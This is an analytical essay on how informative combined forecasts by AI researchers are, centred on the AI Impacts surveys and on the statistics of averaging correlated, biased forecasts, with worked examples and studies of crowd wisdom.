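# When Combined Forecasts by AI Researchers Are Informative

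## What AI researchers are asked, and what would make their combined answer informative

Since at least 2009, survey organisers have asked artificial intelligence (AI) researchers when machines will match human abilities. The answers vary a great deal, and the organisers usually merge them into a combined forecast, for example by taking their mean or median. This forecast is a summary of opinions about a future event, although it looks like a measurement because it has a date and a margin of error and may rest on thousands of replies. How informative it is depends on what the organisers asked, how they merged the replies, and whether the respondents tend to be wrong in the same way.

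### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest and longest-running series of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2016 round drew 352 respondents, and its results appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that the 2022 round reused almost all of the questions and again approached people who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. That round received 738 replies. In October 2023 AI Impacts added four more venues (the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the journal JMLR) and received 2,778 replies. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, found that authors from the added venues held much the same opinions as authors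 from the original two, so the added venues do not by themselves explain why the 2023 answers differ from those of 2022.

In 2023, AI Impacts wrote to everyone whose address it could find, around 20,000 people, and about 15% took part. According to Grace in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, the invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and the organisers had tested the questions on volunteers who reasoned aloud. In its 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts said the survey typically took around 15 minutes and asked for "current best guesses". The software assigned most questions to a random part of the sample, so nobody answered everything, and the best-known result of the 2023 survey is based on answers from 1,714 of the 2,778 respondents.

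That result concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). AI Impacts told respondents that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked them to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", so a machine counts once someone could build it, even if no one buys it. It also asked them to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the answers leave out the chance that a war or a ban stops the research.

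AI Impacts asked other respondents, 774 of them in 2023, about full automation of labor (FAOL). It defined an occupation as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL as the point when this is true of every occupation. Before the FAOL question, these respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then do the same for an occupation they themselves expected to be among the last. The HLMI and FAOL dates are decades apart, although one would expect them to be close, since jobs consist largely of tasks and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

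AI Impacts also used two question formats, and each respondent saw only one. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimated how many years it would take until there was "a small chance (10%)", "an even chance (50%)" and "a high chance (90%)" of the milestone. In the fixed-years format, they estimated the probability that the milestone would arrive within a given number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. Someone with a settled view of the future should give equivalent answers in both formats, but in practice answers to fixed-years questions imply later dates.

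### From three answers to one curve

Either format yields three pairs of a year and a probability. To combine hundreds of these sets, AI Impacts turns each into a cumulative probability curve, which shows the probability that the milestone will have arrived by each future year. The curve starts near zero and never falls, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2041.

An invented respondent, Ruth, answers in the fixed-probabilities format, giving HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. The analysts fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve defined by two numbers, its shape and scale, as closely as possible to her three points. With a shape of 1.5 and a scale of about 17 years, the curve reaches 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 88% at 50, close to her answers. The curve also gives a probability for every year she did not mention. Its 24% at 10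 years, for example, depends as much on the choice of curve as on Ruth's answers. Because every gamma curve climbs towards 100%, the method treats HLMI as certain to arrive eventually, whether or not Ruth believes it will.

Omar, also invented, answers in the fixed-years format, giving 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 and 60% within 50. His fitted curve crosses 50% at about 40 years. The analysts combine the two curves by averaging their heights year by year. At 20 years, Ruth's curve is at 50% and Omar's is at 24%, so the combined curve is at 37%. It crosses 50% a little before year 28. A headline would report that number, although neither of them gave it and the midpoint of their own 50% dates is 30 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls.

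Applied to the real answers about HLMI, with both formats together, the procedure gives these years:

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents in the round | Year in which the combined curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | Recent authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | Recent authors at six venues | 2,778 | 2047 |

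AI Impacts first announced 2059 for the 2022 round. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) attribute the change to 2060 to small revisions in the code and data cleaning. With the revised figure, the date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and by 13 years between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023. The margin of error around the curve also shrank in 2023 because more people answered, which made the estimate of the average opinion more precise. Grace and colleagues note that the individual predictions did not converge.

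AI Impacts has since published the results of its 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The title suggests that expected dates moved closer again.

### Four standards for a combined forecast

Grace and her co-authors caution that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack general forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect progress. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace calls the forecasts "rough estimates". A rough estimate can still be informative in at least four senses. The combined forecast might be more accurate than that of a randomly chosen member of the group. It might be more accurate than a simple rule, such as extending the trend. Its probabilities might match how often the predicted events happen. Or it might give a reader good reason to change a belief.

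The easiest standard for a combined forecast to meet is being more accurate than a randomly chosen member of the group. Suppose three researchers expect a milestone in 4, 20 and 36 years, and it arrives after 10. They miss by 6, 10 and 26 years, an average of 14. Their mean forecast is 20 years and misses by 10, so a journalist who used it did better than one who asked a single researcher at random would do on average. Now suppose that the best score on some relevant test had been rising by four points a year and stood 44 points below the human level when the researchers made their forecasts. Extending that trend would have predicted 11 years, missing by one, so the combined forecast was much less accurate than a simple extrapolation.

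For a reader who could extrapolate progress unaided, the relevant comparison for researchers' forecasts is a simple extrapolation. AI Impacts collects the data for one by asking respondents how long they have worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area has covered in that time. If a researcher has seen a fifth of the distance covered in 5 years, the remaining four fifths will take another 20 years at the same speed. This still relies on the researcher's judgement, but mostly about past progress that the researcher has watched. The extrapolation also assumes constant speed, whereas 60% of the 2023 respondents said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field than in the first. If that acceleration continues, the extrapolation will give dates that are too late.

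The probabilities can be taken at face value only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this requires many events, but HLMI can arrive at most once, and a 50% chance by 2047 is as compatible with arrival in 2030 as in 2070. The 2023 survey provides a better test because it also asked respondents, in the same two question formats, when AI would be able to do 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. Each respondent received four tasks, so each task has about 250 estimates. The tasks still provide fewer than 39 independent tests, because a general speed-up in AI would bring many of them forward together.

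The usual yardstick for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Say that a combined curve had given laundry folding an 80% chance by a certain year and the best-selling novel 30%, and that by then machines could fold laundry but could not write the novel:

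Laundry: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04  
Novel: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09

The mean of the two is 0.065. A person who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a score above that is worse than that of someone who claims no knowledge.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than a miscalibrated one. Suppose three of ten milestones arrive by the deadline. A forecaster who gives all ten a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which three will arrive, and scores 0.21. Another gives 90% to the three that arrive and 10% to the seven that don't. Strictly speaking, this forecaster is miscalibrated, since the events at 90% always happened and those at 10% never did, but the score is better, at 0.01. The second forecast is more useful to anyone planning around particular milestones.

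How far a survey should move a reader's estimate depends on how much more often researchers would give the same answer if it were true than if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, then learns that most surveyed researchers expect it to. If researchers would say this in 80% of the cases in which the milestone was coming and 40% of those in which it was not, their answer is twice as likely if the milestone is coming. The reader's odds should then go from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the estimate from 50% to about 67%. But people who choose a career in AI might expect the milestone in 80% of cases whether or not it was coming. In that case the survey should not change the reader's estimate at all, whether it reached thirty researchers or three thousand.

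How much a combined forecast tells readers also depends on what they already know. Someone who has followed the same trends and read the same papers as the respondents may learn nothing from even an excellent forecast, while someone else can learn from a mediocre one. Grace partly relies on this to defend the surveys in the AI Impacts FAQ, writing that people had often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about human extinction from it, and that the surveys showed this assumption to be wrong. This is a fair point about researchers' opinions. A survey of 2,778 researchers is good evidence of what they think, but their opinions are not necessarily good evidence about the year 2047.

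Grace's other argument does concern the future. Grace argues that every policy on AI relies on a guess about what is coming, and that where no trustworthy model exists, the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unspoken guess of whoever makes the decision. That may well be right, but it leaves open whether the group also predicts better than the ruler or other kinds of forecasters. Two alternatives come up regularly, superforecasters and prediction markets. Superforecasters are people selected for high accuracy in past forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), one way to qualify is a very accurate record on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament on geopolitical questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents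 for a contract that pays a dollar implies a probability of about 30%.

### Which biases a reader can correct

Forecasts can be informative even when they are consistently wrong, as long as readers know the size and direction of the error. If researchers always named dates ten years too late, those dates, taken at face value, would be badly calibrated and probably less accurate than a trend line. But readers who knew about the error could subtract ten years and have an excellent forecast, so the dates should still change their minds.

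Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies provide a real but rough case. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared AI forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that most people had expected too little, while company leaders had expected slightly too much. Todd reckons that a reader who took the leaders' "six months" to mean anything from six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This correction is loose, since it allows for progress to arrive on time or take three times as long. Todd also worked it out after seeing the results, so it will help with the next 18 months only if company leaders remain too optimistic by about the same amount, which is not guaranteed.

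The 2023 survey contains a smaller bias that is easier to fix. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. According to the AI Impacts FAQ, researchers with that background were only 84% as likely to respond as invited researchers in general, so they are under-represented and the combined date is a little later than it would be if everyone had replied. Because AI Impacts knows both the difference in response and the difference in opinion, an analyst could remove this bias by giving their answers more weight. The result would be a better estimate of what all the invited researchers believe, but it would still be wrong if they all expect HLMI too early or too late.

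No one has a correction for that larger error. Measuring the bias in a forecast of HLMI would require knowing when HLMI actually arrives. The nearest substitute is to measure how far off researchers were on tasks whose forecast dates have passed, and apply the same adjustment to HLMI. This assumes that people misjudge a distant, broad goal in the same way as a near, narrow one, which is uncertain.

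Forecasts with an unknown bias can still be informative if the bias is constant, just as a thermometer that is off by a fixed amount still shows how much the water has warmed. If researchers placed every milestone too late by the same unknown number of years, the dates would be unreliable, but the order of the milestones, the gaps between them and the changes from one survey to the next would still be correct. If researchers instead doubled every waiting time, the order would still be correct, but the gaps would be too long.

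If the bias changes between surveys, comparisons over time are unreliable too. The forecast date for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys, and in that time ChatGPT was launched and AI progressed rapidly for a year. Researchers may have learned from these events that HLMI was closer than they had thought. But the events also changed the public mood about AI, and may have made habitually overcautious researchers habitually too bold. Either explanation would account for the 13-year drop, and we can't tell from the headline dates alone which is right.

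## What averaging removes from a group's error and what it leaves

Surveying more people would not have settled which explanation is right. A larger sample brings the average answer closer to the average opinion in the field, but closer to the truth only to the extent that respondents make different mistakes. A short formula separates the errors that averaging removes from those it leaves.

### The error of an average

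Suppose that N researchers each predict the year in which a milestone will arrive. Each researcher's error is the predicted year minus the actual one. It is the sum of a constant bias, b, which all the researchers share, and a part that varies from question to question. If researchers habitually place milestones 15 years too late, b is 15. The varying part averages zero over many questions, and its variance, s², is its average squared size. The error correlation, r, measures how well one researcher's varying part predicts another's. At r = 0 the varying parts are unrelated, and at r = 1 everyone makes the same error. For simplicity, b and s are taken to be the same for every researcher, and r the same for every pair.

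The error of the average answer is then b plus the average of the N varying parts. Its expected square is b² plus the variance of that average, since the varying parts have a mean of zero and the cross term disappears. To find the variance, picture a table with a row and a column for each researcher, where every cell holds the expected product of two people's varying parts. The N cells on the diagonal pair each researcher with himself or herself and hold s². The other N(N − 1) cells hold rs². Adding up all the cells and dividing by N² gives

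Variance of the average = [Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

and therefore

Expected squared error of the average = b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/N]

Only the term s²(1 − r)/N shrinks as more people answer. It comes from private error, such as a slip in arithmetic, an unusual reading of the question or a recent month of failed robot experiments, and one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate. The term rs² comes from error the group shares on a particular question, and b² comes from error it shares on every question.

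Researchers' errors can be correlated without adding up to a bias. Suppose the researchers have all read one paper that is too optimistic about machine translation and another that is too pessimistic about walking robots. They will forecast translation too early and walking too late. Their errors are correlated, because one researcher's error on translation helps predict another's, but the errors run in opposite directions on the two questions, so there is no overall bias toward early or late dates. On any single question, however, correlated error and bias distort the average in the same way, and nobody could tell them apart from the answers.

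The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured b, s or r for forecasts of HLMI. Suppose the bias b is 15 years, s is 30 years and the error correlation r is 0.3. The largest group in the table has 1,714 members, the number of people whose forecasts produced the best-known HLMI result of 2023.

| Forecasters | Bias (b²) | Common to the group on this question (rs²) | Private (s²(1 − r)/N) | Total | Typical error in years |
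|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 270 | 630 | 1,125 | 33.5 |
| 10 | 225 | 270 | 63 | 558 | 23.6 |
| 100 | 225 | 270 | 6.3 | 501.3 | 22.4 |
| 1,714 | 225 | 270 | 0.4 | 495.4 | 22.3 |

The typical error, known as the root mean square error, is the square root of the total. Going from one forecaster to ten cuts it by about ten years, and adding the next 1,704 cuts it by a little over one year. If the same people had made unrelated errors, the full group would typically have missed by 15 years, almost entirely because of bias. With unrelated errors and no bias, it would typically have missed by about nine months.

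An analyst who had only the 1,714 answers would see none of this. The answers would lie about 25 years from their average, which is the square root of 630, the private variance of one person. The usual standard error divides that spread by the square root of the number of respondents, which here gives about 0.6 years. That figure correctly measures how far the average would move if the organisers drew another sample from the same field, but the typical distance between the average and the truth is more than thirty times as large.

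### How many independent forecasters a group is worth

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much information correlation costs. They modelled sources whose errors follow a joint distribution, usually a normal one, and showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of forecasters has the same error correlation, that smaller number follows from the variance above. The average of N correlated forecasters has a variance of s²[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. The average of n independent forecasters, each as erratic as the others, has a variance of s²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of forecasters:

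n = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, n rises towards 1/r and never passes it.

| Error correlation | Effective number in a group of 10 | Effective number in a group of 1,714 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,714 | none |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in practice, yet it makes 1,714 people worth only 95 independent forecasters. Clemen and Winkler describe the upper bounds they found as "remarkably low". Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, also call the result surprising and look for a geometrical way to make it intuitive. It is surprising mostly because the gains shrink so quickly. At a correlation of 0.3, the second forecaster adds about 0.54 of an independent one, the sixth adds 0.13, and the twenty-first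 adds 0.015.

The effective number of forecasters does not account for bias. A group with uncorrelated errors and a 15-year bias has as many effective forecasters as members, but its average is still off by 15 years.

Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects several measurements of the correlation between experts' estimates in real groups. Thirteen managers and salespeople at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages the magazine had sold in a year, each using the same five pieces of information, and their estimates had a mean correlation of 0.60. Studies of other experts found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Broomell and Budescu conclude that consulting many experts is often not worthwhile.

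These figures cannot simply go into the table above, because they measure agreement between opinions and not between errors. Two forecasters who are always right agree perfectly and make no errors at all. A formula that Broomell and Budescu take from work by Hogarth in 1978 deals with this by bringing in validity, the correlation between a judge's estimates and the truth:

Validity of the average = validity of a typical judge × √(N / [1 + (N − 1)c])

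where c is the correlation between the judges' opinions. Say that a typical judge has a validity of 0.5 and that opinions correlate at 0.6, as at *Time*. Averaging thirteen judges then raises the validity to 0.63, and averaging a thousand raises it to 0.65. So the early ceiling survives the change of definition, although a high correlation between opinions is no proof that the judges are wrong.

Broomell and Budescu also modelled where the agreement among judges comes from. They treat each opinion as a weighted average of the available clues plus random noise. Agreement increases when the clues are correlated, when judges weigh them alike, and when there are more clues for everyone to use. It falls when judges are noisy. Recruiting steadier experts would therefore hardly change the average of a thousand opinions. Each expert would be more accurate individually, but averaging already cancels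 the noise.

### Bracketing and diversity

One researcher forecasts a milestone for 2035 and another for 2055, so their average is 2045. If the milestone arrives in 2040, they miss by 5 and 15 years, a mean of 10, while their average misses by only 5. The forecasts fall on opposite sides of the truth, which Larrick and Soll (2006) call bracketing in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, so their errors partly cancel. If the milestone instead arrives in 2060, both researchers are too early, by 25 and 5 years. Their mean miss is 15 years, and their average also misses by 15, because errors in the same direction don't cancel.

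Larrick and Soll point out that if two judges ever bracket the truth, averaging must do better over the whole set of questions than the average judge. In their experiments, people commonly assumed that averaging two estimates would give only average accuracy, which is true only when both judges err in the same direction. Shared bias makes bracketing rarer. Researchers who all expect a milestone decades too late can disagree strongly without any of them predicting too early a date.

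With squared errors the arithmetic is tidier. Each forecaster's error equals the group's error plus that forecaster's distance from the group's average. Squaring this and averaging over the group removes the cross term, since distances from an average sum to zero. What remains is an identity that Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, call the diversity prediction theorem:

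Squared error of the group = average squared error of its members − diversity

Diversity is the variance of the answers around their average. For the two researchers it is 100 whenever the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 2040, the identity gives 25 = 125 − 100, and if it arrives in 2060, it gives 225 = 325 − 100. So averaging reduces squared error even without bracketing, because squaring gives much more weight to the larger error. In the illustrative group of 1,714, average individual error is 1,125 and expected diversity is about 630, which leaves the 495 in the table.

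Greater diversity reduces a group's error only if the members' average error does not rise by as much. Suppose two wild guessers join the researchers and name 2000 and 2090. The average stays at 2045, and diversity rises from 100 to 1,062.5. If the milestone arrives in 2040, the average individual error rises by the same amount, from 125 to 1,087.5, so the group still misses by 5 years. A reader also cannot use the identity to judge a survey in advance, because a reader can calculate the diversity from the answers but not the members' average error, which depends on the outcome. The identity holds for any list of numbers, including random ones, so it is no evidence that a particular group knows anything.

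### When a group beats its members

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *When Is a Crowd Wise?*, turned these ideas into a general condition. They call a crowd wise if its combined forecast has no greater expected squared error than the forecast of a member picked by lottery:

E[(C − Y)²] ≤ E[(P − Y)²]

Y is the outcome, C is the combined forecast (an average, possibly with unequal weights), P is the forecast of the member the lottery picks, and E is the expected value. The lottery's odds can favour members with a good record, so the condition covers a reader who tries to find the best expert and sometimes succeeds.

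Written out, the crowd's side is the squared bias of the combined forecast, plus its variance, minus twice its covariance with the outcome, plus the variance of the outcome. The other side has the same sum for each member, weighted by the lottery's odds. Correlation between members appears only on the crowd's side, where it raises the variance of the combination. When all members have the same b, s and r, the condition shrinks to

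b² + s²[r + (1 − r)/N] ≤ b² + s²

The bias cancels when the average is compared with a single member's forecast, and the remaining comparison holds for every possible r. The average of a biased group keeps the group's bias, but a single member's forecast has the same bias plus all of that member's private error.

The choice between averaging and picking one forecaster is harder when a few forecasters are more skilled than the rest. Suppose that nine of ten forecasters have the illustrative values from before, and that the tenth, an expert, has no bias, a typical error of 20 years and errors unrelated to the others'. The plain average of all ten has a typical error of about 21.5 years, slightly worse than the expert's. But anyone who picks an ordinary member by mistake gets a typical error of 33.5 years. To beat the average in expected squared error, a reader would have to pick the expert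 more than nine times out of ten. The full version of *When is a crowd wise?* concludes more generally that when judges are biased and correlated, one would have to choose a highly skilled judge almost with certainty to beat the average. Davis-Stober and colleagues make an exception for some intellectual tasks in which a group can reliably identify its best member, but long-range forecasting is hardly one of these.

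Their analysis also changes the usual advice on whom to include, which is to seek forecasters whose errors are independent. They found that a crowd gains most over its members when errors are as negatively correlated as possible, so that one forecaster tends to be late when another is early. For example, if an unbiased forecaster with a typical error of 10 years is paired with one who is just as good but whose errors correlate with the first one's at 0.9, the pair's typical error is 9.7 years. Pairing the first forecaster with a weaker one, whose typical error is 14 years but whose errors are uncorrelated with the first one's, lowers it to 8.6 years, or to 6.2 if the correlation is −0.5. For a survey of AI researchers, this suggests that another thousand authors from the same conferences would add less than a few people who are individually less accurate but wrong for different reasons.

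Sports betting is a hard test because the bias is large and known. Bettors on American football wager against a point spread, the margin by which bookmakers expect the stronger team to win. In an example on the blog Data Colada, the New England Patriots were 6.5-point favourites over the Pittsburgh Steelers, so a bet on the Patriots paid off only if they won by seven or more. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice Versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had enthusiastic fans wager over $20,000 during a season against spreads that the researchers had shifted against the favourites, so a wise crowd would have bet on the underdogs.

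The crowd predicted the favourite 89% of the time, according to *Does the wisdom of crowds prevail when betting on football?* (2010), a University of Chicago press release. When the researchers warned bettors that they had raised the spreads, the share fell only to 83%. The preference for favourites grew as bettors gained experience over the season. Simmons and colleagues attribute this to the way fans explained their wins and losses, which encouraged them to go with their intuition. Using a majority vote may also have exaggerated this preference, since if 60% of fans back the favourite in each game, the crowd's prediction is always the favourite.

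Davis-Stober and colleagues then re-analysed the data with their own condition. They confirmed that shifting the spreads had made individuals more biased, and agreed that the crowd was not particularly accurate. But in every version of the experiment, the crowd's predictions were still better than those of its members. The two papers do not really conflict, because Simmons and colleagues asked whether the crowd was right about the games, while Davis-Stober and colleagues asked whether a fan would have done better to consult the crowd than another fan.

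Simmons and colleagues also found that changing the question, rather than the size of the crowd, removed the bias. When fans estimated the difference in points instead of betting against a spread, their predictions were unbiased and much better. The fans already had the relevant knowledge, but their bets against the spread didn't reflect it.

A crowd's advantage over its members also depends on the number of questions. In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019) collected more than 500,000 answers from nearly 2,000 people to 1,000 questions in 50 subject areas, from dating buildings to predicting elections. They used the median as the crowd's answer, or the most popular choice for multiple-choice questions. On a single question, the crowd was on average more accurate than about 65% of individual answers. Over the 20 questions in a subject area, it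 was more accurate than about 85% of individuals, because even the best people did badly on some questions and the crowd was more consistent.

Only five of the 50 areas involved future events, so the percentages may not carry over to forecasts about AI, but the direction probably does. For HLMI, the single-question figure is the more relevant one. If it held, roughly a third of the respondents would turn out to have been closer than the combined forecast, though nobody can say now which ones.

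### Seeing other people's answers

Errors become more alike when people know what others think. Lorenz and colleagues measured this with 144 students in Zurich, in twelve sessions of twelve. Each student sat alone at a computer and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the length of the border with Italy and the number of murders in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row. They saw nobody else's answers for two questions, the group's average after each round for another two, and everyone's answers from all previous rounds for the remaining two. The researchers paid students for each estimate within 40% of the truth, paid more for closer ones, and did not reward agreement.

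The groups started with a shared bias. Because a few enormous guesses pulled the ordinary mean far too high, Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean, which works with ratios instead of differences. Before any student had seen another's answer, the geometric mean of the first estimates was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. For the border, it was 338 kilometres, when the true length was 734. Asking more students of the same kind would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been near 338.

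When students could see other answers, the diversity of their estimates fell sharply. The group's error fell only slightly, mainly when students saw the group's average, and the drop was not significant. Lorenz and colleagues explain the drop as an accident of the questions: the ordinary mean on the screen was higher than most of the estimates, so it drew students upwards, and the truth happened to lie in that direction.

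They also extended the idea of bracketing to groups of twelve by measuring how central the truth was among the answers. A group scored 6 if the truth lay between the two middle estimates, 5 if it took the four middle estimates to enclose it, and so on down to 0 if the truth lay outside the whole range. Groups whose members saw other answers scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not. Their members also became more confident relative to students who had answered alone.

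The diversity identity implies that if diversity fell and the group's error stayed about the same, the average individual error must have fallen. So the students benefited on average from seeing other answers, because their estimates were less scattered around a group figure that was about as good as before. But outsiders who wanted to learn something from the spread of the estimates were worse off.

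If everyone in the illustrative group of 1,714 saw the average and moved halfway towards it, the average would not change, and its typical error would stay at 22.3 years. The typical individual error would fall from 33.5 years to 25.5. But the spread would halve, from 25 years to 12.5, and the error correlation would rise from 0.3 to 0.63. A reader who treated the spread as a guide to uncertainty would become twice as sure, even though the average was no more accurate. The effective number of forecasters would also fall, to 1.6, because it compares the group with one of its members, and the members would have improved.

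Other studies disagree about how much harm social influence does. Simoiu and colleagues found that showing people the crowd's answer so far made the final crowd answer worse, but showing them the three most recent answers, or the three most confident ones, made little difference. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* notes that experiments have found both large benefits and herding. The effect seems to depend a good deal on the group's initial estimates. According to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, exchanging estimates in a group that is already biased concentrates the answers around the biased value, so the group appears to agree on an answer that may be far from the truth. Simoiu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which the group improved when the organisers slipped correct answers in among the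 participants' own.

Researchers who take part in the AI Impacts surveys fill in the questionnaire separately, but they have followed the same field for years, so they are not exactly like either the isolated students or the connected ones.

### What nobody in the group knows

Exchanging or averaging opinions can only use what someone in the group already knows. Suppose a milestone depends on whether an untried training method will work. Well-informed, impartial researchers who had no contact with one another could still all miss the date by many years, because they all lack that fact.

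Davis-Stober and colleagues allow for this by giving the outcome a variance of its own. That variance appears on both sides of their condition, so it doesn't affect whether the crowd beats its members, and no method of combining answers removes it. The formula for the error of an average measures errors from the actual date, so it includes this variance in rs². An unforeseen discovery that brings a milestone forward by ten years shifts every forecaster's error by ten years in the same direction. The error correlation can therefore be well above zero even among forecasters who share no training, reading or temperament.

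Bias is easier to deal with in principle because it repeats. Steyvers and Miller explain in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence* that ordinary averaging cannot remove systematic distortions, but that an analyst who tracks judgments over time can learn and correct them. They report that Turner and colleagues estimated a separate correction for each forecaster before combining the forecasts, and that the result was more accurate than combining the uncorrected forecasts. They also note that weather forecasters have more opportunity than most to adjust their probabilities, because the events they predict happen often.

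HLMI will provide at most one outcome against which to check forecasts. Suppose a combined forecast names 2047 and HLMI arrives in 2060. The group might tend to forecast 13 years too early, which would be worth knowing for the next forecast. But with the illustrative value of 270 for rs², an unbiased group of any size would typically miss by about 16 years, so a miss of 13 would be unremarkable. Having 2,000 respondents instead of 20 would not help decide between these explanations, because they would all be forecasting the same outcome.

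The 39 narrower tasks in the 2023 survey provide more outcomes, but these are not independent. The formula for the effective number applies to questions as well as to people. If the group's errors on different tasks correlated at 0.3, the 39 tasks would be equivalent to about 3.1 independent tests of the group's bias, and doubling the list to 78 would raise that only to about 3.2.

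## Why AI researchers may err in the same direction

Nobody can yet measure the bias of AI researchers from their record, because there are too few outcomes to check. The alternative is to look for influences that could push many of their answers in one direction and assess the strength of the evidence for each.

### Why disagreement does not rule out shared error

Researchers can disagree widely and still share an error, so the spread of a century or so in predictions of human-level AI doesn't show that the people who make them think independently. Suppose four researchers start from the same benchmark, whose trend points to human-level scores in 2050. One subtracts 10 years because investment is growing, one keeps the date, and the other two add 15 and 35 years because robots are still clumsy. Their forecasts run from 2040 to 2085. Now suppose the benchmark's questions had leaked into the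 training data, and a clean version would have pointed to 2070. All four started from a date 20 years too early, but their forecasts would have differed by the same 45 years if they had used the clean version.

The spread of AI researchers' answers is not evidence of how large the error in their common starting point is. AI Impacts concludes only that many individual predictions must be inaccurate, since they range over a century, but that they may still be informative when taken together.

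### Who answers

A survey has participation bias if the people who answer it hold different opinions from those who don't. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues consider this normal for a large expert survey, and cite an analysis that would predict about 10% for a mailing list as long as theirs. But a normal response rate doesn't rule out a large bias. If the 85% who did not answer in 2023 expected HLMI ten years later on average than the 15% who did, the average for everyone invited would be 8.5 years later than the average of the replies. Enthusiasts may be more willing to take part, which would make the combined date too early.

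The organisers tried to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Besides keeping the invitation vague, in a 2023 pilot they offered $50 to 5% of their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded much more often, so the organisers offered it to everyone, and they sent at least four reminders. But the emails linked to earlier rounds and named some of the organisers, so a curious recipient could easily find out what the survey was about.

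Grace and colleagues then looked up public information on 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as invited researchers in general. Most of these traits had no significant connection with the HLMI date a respondent gave, so the imbalances probably do little harm. But the check is only mildly reassuring, because comparing people on traits that don't predict their forecasts can't show whether those who answered have unusual forecasts.

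Earlier surveys leave the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a response rate of 21% for 2016 and only small differences between respondents and non-respondents, but traits that were not measured could still have biased the results. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of NeurIPS and ICML authors with a response rate of about 20%. Respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in universities and had weaker publication records.

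Public predictions give a rough idea of how much self-selection could matter. The *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is AI Impacts' edited version of a collection of such predictions commissioned by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates roughly a decade later than the public predictions, although the gap varied a lot and in one case ran slightly the other way. People who volunteer a prediction are presumably a more unusual group than people who accept $50 to fill in a questionnaire, so participation bias in the AI Impacts surveys is probably smaller than a decade, but this is a guess.

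### Common information

AI researchers read many of the same papers, use the same benchmarks and follow the same news. If their forecasts depend on this shared information, the forecasts should move together when something dramatic happens.

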